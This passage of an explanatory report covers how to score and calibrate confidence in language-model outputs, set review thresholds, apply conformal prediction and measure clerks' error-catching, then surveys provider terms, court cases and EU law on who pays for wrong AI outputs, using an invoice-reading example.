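If two readings both return €1,240, with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, the score is 92.5%, the average of their 100% agreement and 85% mean confidence. With only two samples, this average ranked answers better than either signal alone did with eight. In mathematics its AUROC was 84%, compared with 71% for a single stated confidence. Law was the hardest subject, with an AUROC of 57% for a single stated confidence and 65% for the two-sample average, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a confidence score for contract advice.

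### Disagreement between programs

For programs, disagreement gives a mathematical bound on the error rate. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 models write ten programs for each of several hundred small tasks, then ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs. Let E be the chance that a randomly chosen program gives a wrong result on a random input, and I the chance that two such programs give different results. When two programs differ, at least one is wrong, so

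I ≤ E + E = 2E

The error rate is therefore at least half the rate of disagreement, and calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the right results. For example, if the company has the model read 10,000 invoices twice and the totals differ on 80, at least 80 of the 20,000 readings are wrong, an error rate of at least 0.4%.

On two standard collections of tasks, the programs disagreed on 69% and 66% of the tasks where they made errors. With GPT-4o, sampling more programs per task revealed more of these tasks, from 33% to 40% with two programs to about 70% with ten and about 82% with fifty. A higher temperature also helped, because it made the programs more varied.

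The bound gives a minimum error rate but no maximum. If a model makes the same mistake every time, E can be 100% while I is zero. In tasks where Valentin and colleagues saw no disagreement, the average error rate was still 19% on one collection and 5% on the other, compared with 30% and 11% for all tasks. An invoice model that always returns the amount due after a deposit, or always misapplies one supplier's tax rate, would also show no disagreement. The company has to find such errors in other ways, such as the arithmetic checks and clerks' readings of random samples.

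### How well calibrated current models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34%, but the chance was 10% according to official life tables.

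*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence each time averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, was the worst, at 0.367.

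Stronger models can still be badly overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Of these, 87 turned out to be clear and still open. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 71%. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

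On some tasks, a model's stated confidence doesn't even indicate which of its answers are more likely to be right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six leading models, confidence in a judgement about an author's age carried no useful information about whether the judgement was right.

Reading a printed total is much easier than any of these tasks, so an invoice model may well be underconfident, assigning a score of 90% to outputs that are right 99% of the time. The company can check by grouping a few thousand past outputs by score and having clerks count the errors in each group. It then knows how often outputs scored at 90% are right for its own invoices, until the model or the mix of invoices changes.

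### Setting a threshold

Suppose the model gets 100 of the month's 10,000 invoices wrong, and the company passes the invoices with the lowest scores to clerks. If the clerks correct every error they see, the results might be:

| Invoices passed to clerks | Invoices paid automatically | Wrong payments | Error rate among automatic payments | Clerks and errors together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | €4,000 |
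| 200 | 9,800 | 60 | 0.61% | €2,800 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 25 | 0.28% | €3,000 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 10 | 0.14% | €6,400 |

Passing the first 200 invoices to a person costs €400 and prevents 40 errors, which would have cost €1,600. Passing on the next 800 costs €1,600 but prevents only 35 errors, which would have cost €1,400. At these prices, an invoice is worth passing on when its chance of an error is above 5%. With a calibrated score, the company can set the threshold at 95%. If the score is uncalibrated but ranks well, the company has to find the right threshold from past invoices. If the score is unrelated to the errors, passing on 1,000 invoices prevents only about ten errors, and the company would do better to pass on none.

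A single threshold doesn't suit invoices of different sizes. For the €8,400 invoice, the break-even chance of a tenfold overpayment is 1 in 37,800, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.997%. No company has enough past cases to check whether a score that high is accurate, so the clerks should read the large invoices whatever the score.

Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer when no confidence threshold is set. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions and measures their hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to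 50% because it answers more often when uncertain. If a coffee stain covers the total on an invoice, a model that returns "unreadable" may be more useful than one with slightly higher average accuracy.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any score, even a badly calibrated one, into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the standard version. For the invoice total, it works like this:

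1. Clerks record the right totals of n past invoices.
2. For each invoice, the model lists several candidate totals with a probability for each. The invoice's score is 1 minus the probability of the right total, or 1 if the right total is not on the list. A high score means that the model rated the right answer as unlikely.
3. The company chooses a, the share of misses it will accept, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
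4. For a new invoice, the program accepts every candidate total whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 past invoices and a = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the program keeps every total to which the model gives a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives €8,400 a probability of 97% and €84,000 a probability of 3%, only €8,400 remains and the program can pay it. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, both amounts remain and a clerk has to decide.

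The set contains the right total at least 99% of the time if the past and new invoices are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 invoices was equally likely. The new invoice's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, and 990 of those ranks are within the threshold. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 99.1%, so the method is not overly cautious. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets are larger. If the right total is missing from the model's list for ten of the 999 past invoices, the threshold is 1 and the program would have to accept every possible amount.

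The 99% guarantee is of little use to a company whose model is already right on 99% of invoices. To keep the average number of wrong automatic payments to ten a month, the company needs a = 0.001, which requires at least 999 past invoices. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so one strange invoice there could send thousands of new ones to the clerks.

The guarantee also applies only to the average across all invoices. If 5% of the invoices are handwritten, the sets could contain the right total for 99.9% of the printed invoices but only 82% of the handwritten ones, and the overall figure would still be 99%. The company can calculate a separate threshold for handwritten invoices, but it needs at least 99 handwritten invoices to do this for a 99% guarantee.

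Drift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If the share of handwritten invoices rises from 5% to 20%, the overall figure falls from 99% to about 96%, and the company gets no warning. A provider's update could also lower the figure by making the model more confident but no more accurate. The company has to recalculate the threshold from recent invoices after a known change, and have clerks read a random sample of the automatic payments to detect changes it doesn't know about.

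### Filtering the claims in a summary

In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto extended the method to free text. For the contract summaries, a program would split each summary into claims, such as "either party can leave with 90 days' notice", give each claim a confidence score and delete those that score below a threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains how to set that threshold. Lawyers mark every claim in a set of past summaries as true or false. For each summary, the company finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims, then picks one of these thresholds by rank, as with the invoices. If a is 0.1, at least 90% of the filtered summaries will on average contain no false claim.

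Here too, the average can hide poor results for one group, such as contracts in a foreign language. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a version of the guarantee that holds for each group, even with a limited number of past cases. It also notes that a filter can meet its guarantee while keeping very few claims, since even an empty summary contains no false ones. The filter might, for example, delete a true statement that the contract renews automatically for five years.

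Claims can also depend on one another. If the filter deletes the clause that sets a penalty, a later sentence beginning "The company would therefore owe" loses its support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a fix that maps which claims follow from which and applies the guarantee to groups of connected claims, so that each remaining claim keeps the steps that support it.

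### How well people catch the errors

All the figures in the threshold table assume that clerks correct every error in the invoices they review. If they approve ten of the 40 wrong outputs among the first 200 invoices, the company makes 70 wrong payments instead of 60, and its cost rises from €2,800 to €3,200. This is still cheaper than having no clerks, but the company should know how often its clerks miss errors.

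Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. The company's clerks resemble those experts, though clerks with long queues also have a reason to hurry.

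*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates may be lower than in ordinary use because participants gave their own answer first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

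In visual searches, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A clerk who checks all 10,000 invoices may stop looking carefully because only one in 100 contains an error. Among the 200 invoices with the lowest confidence scores, one in five is wrong. A good confidence score can therefore keep clerks alert as well as save them time.

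Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate may also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with a language model as the reviewer, so the result is only suggestive for people. The reviewer could look up the figures in a draft, at a cost. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true share was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they told it the true share, it always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. A company that tells its clerks the model is "99% accurate" should therefore add that errors are much more common among the invoices in their queue.

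*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on designs that reduce over-reliance. Asking people to decide before they see the AI system's answer helps. A clerk could type the total from the page, and the program would show the model's total only if the two differed. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify. For an invoice, this means showing where on the page the model found the amount rather than giving a paragraph of reasons. Correcting an amount should also take no more clicks than approving it.

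The company can measure how well its clerks catch errors by adding invoices with known errors to their queue and removing them before payment. If the clerks catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 71% to 87%. Planting errors also makes errors less rare in the queue. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, so the company should copy them from real mistakes, such as the credit note the model read as an invoice.

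Reviewing a contract summary is harder because the person can't check it at a glance. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that people who had fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A finance director who reads a clear half-page summary of a 40-page contract may feel well informed and never notice that the renewal clause is missing. For important contracts, a lawyer can read the contract and list the clauses that matter before opening the summary. This takes most of the time the summary was supposed to save, so the company has to decide which contracts are important enough to check this way.

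## What contracts and the law say about who pays for a wrong output

Some wrong outputs will get past the checks and the clerks. If the model misreads an invoice and the payments company loses money, whether the company can recover the loss from the model's provider depends mostly on the contract between them. This is because laws on defective products chiefly protect people who suffer injury or damage to their belongings, not businesses that lose money.

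### What providers promise about accuracy

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The customer must accept that factual statements in outputs may be false and that nobody should rely on them without checking. It must also tell its own users this, so a firm that sold the payments program to other companies would have to warn them. Anthropic supplies its services and outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors.

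OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 warrants that the services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation says that a certain setting forces answers into a fixed format, a customer who gets answers in another format might have a claim. A wrong total in the right format does not breach this warranty unless the documentation states an error rate for such tasks. The agreement also makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs.

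OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that output from its financial tools may be "inaccurate, delayed, or outdated" and leave the customer responsible for any decision based on it. A customer who lets one of OpenAI's agents make purchases or payments is also responsible for those transactions, and must monitor the accounts and report errors to the bank.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) told developers to use discretion before relying on generated content, including code, and made them responsible for how they used it. The current version dates from March 2026. It makes developers solely responsible for all actions and tasks that Google's service performs, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and uses an AI model to summarise them.

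Sellers of ordinary software also limit their promises. Google Cloud warrants for one year that its "Premium Software", which customers run on their own systems, will perform materially as documented. If it doesn't, Google will repair it, replace it or refund what the customer prepaid. These are the customer's only remedies under that warranty. If such a program misread "1.240" and the company overpaid a supplier, Google would owe the company one of these remedies but would not have to cover the overpayment.

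That warranty is still more useful to a customer than a similar one for a model would be, because the customer can prove that an ordinary function did not behave as documented. A model has no full specification to check a wrong total against, and providers do not promise that the model will stay the same.

### Caps and indemnities

A liability cap is the most that one party has to pay the other, whatever the loss. Anthropic sets its cap at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The company also excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits and the cost of finding a replacement service. Both limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and knew that such a loss was possible.

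OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a 12-month cap too, but lifts it for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. Anthropic's terms make no exception for gross negligence. A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect in January 2026, and ConductAtlas reports that it keeps the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses. Both companies' limits apply only as far as the law permits, and some countries don't let a business exclude liability for serious fault.

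The cap is low because the service is cheap. If the provider charges one cent per invoice, the company pays €1,200 a year for 120,000 invoices and could recover at most that amount.

An indemnity is a promise to defend the other party against claims from outsiders and to pay what a court awards them. The providers' indemnities cover claims about intellectual property. Google Cloud offers one for its use of training data and another for the generated output. If a publisher sued the payments company because a contract summary reproduced several pages of its handbook, the provider might have to take over the case. Anthropic's liability cap does not apply to its indemnity, so Anthropic could owe far more than a year's fees.

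Anthropic's indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own inputs, from changes to an output, or from combining the output with other firms' technology. OpenAI has similar exceptions, and another for customers who switched off its filters or ignored its citations. Both indemnities cover claims that someone else owns the output, so they would not help a company that paid €84,000 instead of €8,400 because an output was wrong.

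Customers also indemnify providers. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer must cover third-party claims related to the applications it builds. ConductAtlas describes a similar duty for the customer's data and applications in Google Cloud's October 2026 terms. Anthropic's narrower version covers claims about the customer's inputs and other data, and about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

### Following the €84,000 payment

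The company owed its supplier €8,400 and paid ten times as much. Its best claim is against the supplier, because most legal systems let people recover money they paid by mistake. If the supplier sends back the €75,600, the company loses only some staff time. But suppose the supplier is insolvent and the money is gone.

The company's claim against the provider would probably fail because the provider never promised a correct total. If an arbitrator found a breach anyway, the provider could argue that the overpayment was an indirect loss. If the company won that argument too, the cap would limit the award to €1,200, or 1.6% of its loss. Under Anthropic's terms, a European customer would also have to arbitrate the case in Dublin, which would probably cost more than €1,200.

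There may be three firms in the chain. If the company bought the payments program from a software firm, and the program calls the provider's model, the software firm is the developer and the company is only the deployer.

| Claim | What it would rest on | What is likely to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Company against supplier | The supplier received money it was not owed | The supplier has no money |
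| Company against software firm | A promise of accuracy in their contract, if there is one | A disclaimer, a cap or a review that the company failed to do |
| Software firm against provider | The provider's terms | No promise of accuracy; a cap at 12 months' fees |
| Company directly against provider | General law, since they have no contract | The loss is purely financial; the software firm may have to indemnify the provider |

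If the software firm promised accuracy, it pays the company for the loss and can't recover the money from the provider. Otherwise, the company bears the loss. The provider pays little or nothing in either case.

A software firm that makes such a promise also risks facing many claims at once. Suppose it has 50 customers like this company, and an update makes the model misplace the decimal point on one common layout. If each customer overpays €75,600 and can't get it back, the firm faces claims of €3.78 million. It paid the provider €60,000 in fees for the year.

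### What buyers and vendors now negotiate

The terms above are standard forms, and a large customer may get better ones. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a September 2026 post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes what the parties ask for when a vendor uses AI to do contracted work instead of selling access to a model. The payments company would have this kind of contract if it hired an outsourcing firm that used AI to read its invoices.

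Buyers argue that a vendor should be responsible for its work whatever tools it used, because the vendor chose the model and is best placed to test it. Vendors reply that outputs are probabilistic and depend on what the customer sends, and that their fees are too low to cover open-ended liability. The invoice example supports the point about fees. If 1% of outputs are wrong and each costs €40, a vendor that paid for every error would owe €4,000 a month, or 40 cents per invoice. That is 40 times the one cent assumed for the model, though an outsourcing firm could charge more.

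The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that there is no settled market practice on who pays for a wrong output. Broad disclaimers are still common for standard AI products, but buyers of contracted services increasingly ask for measurable accuracy standards, testing duties, human review at agreed points, and real remedies. The firm recommends that the vendor bear the risks of producing the work and the customer bear the risks of using it.

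For the invoices, the vendor would be responsible if its system misread a clean scan. The company would be responsible if it sent the scan without its second page, or if the contract required a clerk to approve payments above €5,000 and the company skipped that step. Responsibility for an unannounced change to the model is harder to assign, because neither of them controlled it. Under Morgan Lewis' approach, the vendor would probably be responsible, because it chose the model and agreed to test it.

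A contract that sets an accuracy standard also needs a method for measuring it, or the parties will argue about what the results mean. Suppose the vendor promises at most 1% wrong outputs, and clerks find six errors in 300 invoices. The observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the vendor can argue that it kept its promise and the sample was unlucky. The parties could instead agree that clerks will check 1,000 random invoices each quarter, at a cost of €2,000, and that the vendor fails if more than 15 are wrong. A vendor with a true error rate of 1% would fail in about 5% of quarters, and a vendor with a rate of 2% would fail in about 85%.

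The usual remedy for a failure is also modest. Morgan Lewis suggests that the vendor first correct or redo defective work. It also suggests keeping ordinary defects under the contract's general liability cap, with separate or higher caps for matters such as data protection. Rereading the €8,400 invoice does not recover the €75,600, so a company that worries about rare large errors should negotiate the general cap as well as the error rate.

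### The airline that answered for its chatbot

A contract between a company and its model provider doesn't bind people outside it. If the model reads €8,400 as €840, the supplier can still demand the other €7,560, and the company can't use the model's error as a defense.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia applied this principle to a chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the claim.

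The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving untrue information to someone to whom you owe a duty of care, who then suffers a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

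This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision isn't specifically about language models. The tribunal also didn't have to consider whether the airline could recover the money from the software's supplier. A firm whose supplier uses standard terms like those above probably couldn't recover it.

### Google's summaries and the meaning of a disclaimer

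In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as Google's own statements. German courts have generally held a search engine responsible for the content of other people's pages only after someone has notified it of a clear violation. A company can't rely on that protection for its own statements, even if it drew them from other people's pages.

Google both trained the model and published the summaries, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between two firms. If a newspaper published a hosted model's summaries on its own site, the same reasoning would apply first to the newspaper, but it would not settle whether the model's provider was also liable.

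A court in the US state of Georgia had reached a different result in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and did not publish it. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned of possible errors and the journalist did not believe the accusation. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any actual loss.

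The warnings mattered in *Walters* because the only reader knew about them and checked the answer. The payments program pays any valid amount it receives, with no one reading the output first, so a warning doesn't prevent wrong payments unless the company adds a check or has a clerk review the amounts. The warning does help the provider argue that the company knew of the risk and chose to accept it.

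### American cases with more than one firm

American courts have seldom had to divide the loss from a wrong output between a provider and a developer. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. His mother sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, and Google, which she alleged had contributed the underlying technology and helped build it into the app.

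In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if the mother proved her allegations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The ruling shows that an American court may hold a model's supplier liable for an injury, at least if the supplier helped build the product. A provider that only sells access through an API would have a better defence.

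In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools Workday supplies to employers discriminated by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software. That theory comes from discrimination law, and it doesn't give a business a claim when software misreads an invoice.

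In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the people who used the wrong output paid for it. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by the citations when the court questioned them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers were responsible for checking their citations, and OpenAI was not a party to the case.

In the United States, the payments company would also face the economic loss rule, which most states apply in some form. Under this rule, a business that suffers only a financial loss from a defective product generally has to rely on its contract, which in this case includes the provider's disclaimer and €1,200 cap.

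### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and the member states' deadline for passing them is also 9 December. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Products on the market before then stay under the old rules. A model released in October 2026 would come under the new rules only if the provider later changed it enough for it to count legally as a new product.

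Lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 rules covered software. The new Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and its preamble names AI systems. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

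The Directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury from a tenfold dose | Yes, including resulting costs such as lost earnings |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a family's kitchen | Yes |
| Loss of private photographs | Yes, as data not used for professional purposes |
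| Damage to a machine used only in a factory | No, because its use is exclusively professional |
| Corruption of a company's accounts | No, because the data are professional |
| The €75,600 overpayment | No, because the loss is purely financial and the victim is a company |

The preamble states that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability. The Directive would therefore not cover the invoice error, even if the victim were a self-employed plumber who had paid too much.

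German law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses from simple negligence outside a contract. French law is more generous in principle, but it requires parties who have a contract to sue under that contract, so the company would still be bound by the provider's terms.

### A wrong dose instead of a wrong total

The Directive matters much more if the same kind of error injures someone. Suppose a software firm sells hospitals a program that sends scanned prescriptions to a hosted model and passes the dose to the pharmacy. A doctor writes 0.5 mg, the model returns 5 mg, and the overdose damages the patient's kidneys.

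The patient can sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the program. The Directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the main manufacturer built it into the product and it made the product defective. Components include software and digital services that a product needs to perform its functions, so the patient could also sue the model's provider. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. The hospital may also be liable under ordinary medical law.

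A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court has to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after its release. One wrong output doesn't by itself prove a defect, since nobody can expect a program that reads handwriting to make no mistakes. But patients can probably expect a program that handles medicines to reject a dose ten times the normal one.

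A patient would normally find it very hard to prove a defect in an opaque model, but the Directive helps. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a firm refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely. According to the preamble, a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The firms can rebut any of these presumptions.

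Manufacturers also have defences. A manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence fails if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, so the maker of a hosted model can't rely only on the condition of the version it first released. Another defence applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. Models are well known to misread numbers, so a court would probably reject this defence for a wrong dose.

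The model's provider has one defence that the software firm lacks. A component's maker is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the main manufacturer's instructions, so the provider could argue that the real defect was the missing check on doses. It could also cite its terms. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and ConductAtlas reports that Google's terms prohibit clinical uses. These clauses don't bind the patient, because the Directive forbids firms to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. But they may help the provider show that the software firm used the model in a way the provider had warned against.

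It is also uncertain how courts will treat harm caused by words. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied the same distinction under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is also only information. That argument seems weaker for the prescription program, which passes a number to other software rather than giving a person advice to consider.

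### Recovering the money from another firm

If the provider is also liable, the software firm can pay the patient €500,000 and then seek a contribution from the provider. How they share the amount depends on national law. The provider's standard terms may limit the contribution, however. Anthropic's liability cap, for example, expressly covers claims under "strict product liability". If the software firm had paid €60,000 in fees over the year, the provider would argue that it owes no more than that.

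The Directive doesn't make clear whether this argument would succeed. It lets a manufacturer agree not to seek recovery from the maker of a software component if that maker is a very small or small enterprise. This could mean that large providers can't protect themselves this way, since the exception for small firms would otherwise be unnecessary. But the Directive could also be read as protecting injured people while leaving large companies free to divide losses between themselves. Until a court decides, the software firm should assume it may have to bear most of the €500,000 and insure itself accordingly.

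### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, mainly imposes duties and fines, and it gives someone harmed by a wrong output no right to compensation. It uses "provider" both for the maker of a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI, and for the firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, which may be a developer using somebody else's model.

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to firms that want to build on them. The documentation must help those firms understand what the model can and can't do, and includes details such as its intended tasks, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Makers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers that breach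 these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The payments company can use this documentation to decide what to test. The Act doesn't require the model's maker to state an error rate for reading invoices, or to compensate a customer if the documentation is wrong. A false statement in it might support a claim under national law, which is one reason for the company to keep a copy.

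The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment, checks on people's creditworthiness and many medical devices. The firm that sells such a system must make it appropriately accurate and declare its level of accuracy in the instructions. It must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The prescription program would probably be a high-risk system, so its maker could demand more from the model's provider than the standard terms offer.

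The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the start to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The date does not affect the payments company, because reading invoices is not a high-risk use.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims for damage caused by AI systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business that loses money through a wrong output therefore still depends on its contracts and on national laws that mostly predate language models.

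## Where responsibility for errors should sit

Under standard contracts and the law, the company that used the model's output bears most of the cost of a wrong invoice. People who want someone else to bear it usually ask who could have prevented the error, who knew of the risk, who profits from the system, or who can afford to pay.

Economists have mostly asked how liability can prevent harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to AI systems, under which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one leaves that party with too little reason to take care.

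### The company that deploys the model

In *AI and Liability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for mistakes its human writers publish and bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If faulty AI were an excuse in these cases, a company could save wages and escape liability by replacing its staff with a model. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability may make some uses unprofitable, such as AI doctors and lawyers, but they see no reason for the law to accommodate systems that can't be trusted.

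The deployer also has many ways to prevent harm. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that the deployer usually controls the system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, and decides when a person steps in. The payments company knows that a particular output will trigger an €84,000 payment, while the provider receives only an image and a prompt. The company also gains more from the arrangement. At one cent per invoice, the provider earns €100 a month from the company, which saves about €16,000 compared with processing every invoice by hand.

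The comparison with employees is weaker when the deployer and the provider are different firms. In Schneier and Sanders' main example, Google's AI search summaries, Google is both. An employer can retrain a clerk who keeps misreading one supplier's bills, but the payments company can't correct the model's weights. So the argument shows that the company should answer to its suppliers, but not that it should bear the whole loss in the end.

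### The provider

Only the provider can repair a hosted model, and one repair helps every customer. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose €4,000 a month to errors, and an improvement costing €1 million would halve the error rate. The improvement would save them €2 million a month in total, but only the provider could make it, and its contracts protect it from nearly all of the losses. The provider may still make the improvement to win customers, but only if customers measure error rates well enough to notice.

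Some people therefore favour strict liability, under which a firm must pay for harm even if it was not careless. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article republished from The Conversation, argues that this would shift risk from society to the companies seeking revenue from AI. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, also want makers to be responsible for their machines. They report that when the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company argued in the same document that the claims would restrain protected speech and that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy.

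The main difficulty with making the provider pay for every error is that it doesn't know what an output is for. It charges the same for reading a lunch receipt as for a prescription, so it would have to raise its prices for everyone or forbid the dangerous uses. Customers would also be less careful if the provider covered all their losses. The payments company, for example, would have no financial reason to have clerks read its most doubtful invoices.

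### Both, with recourse between them

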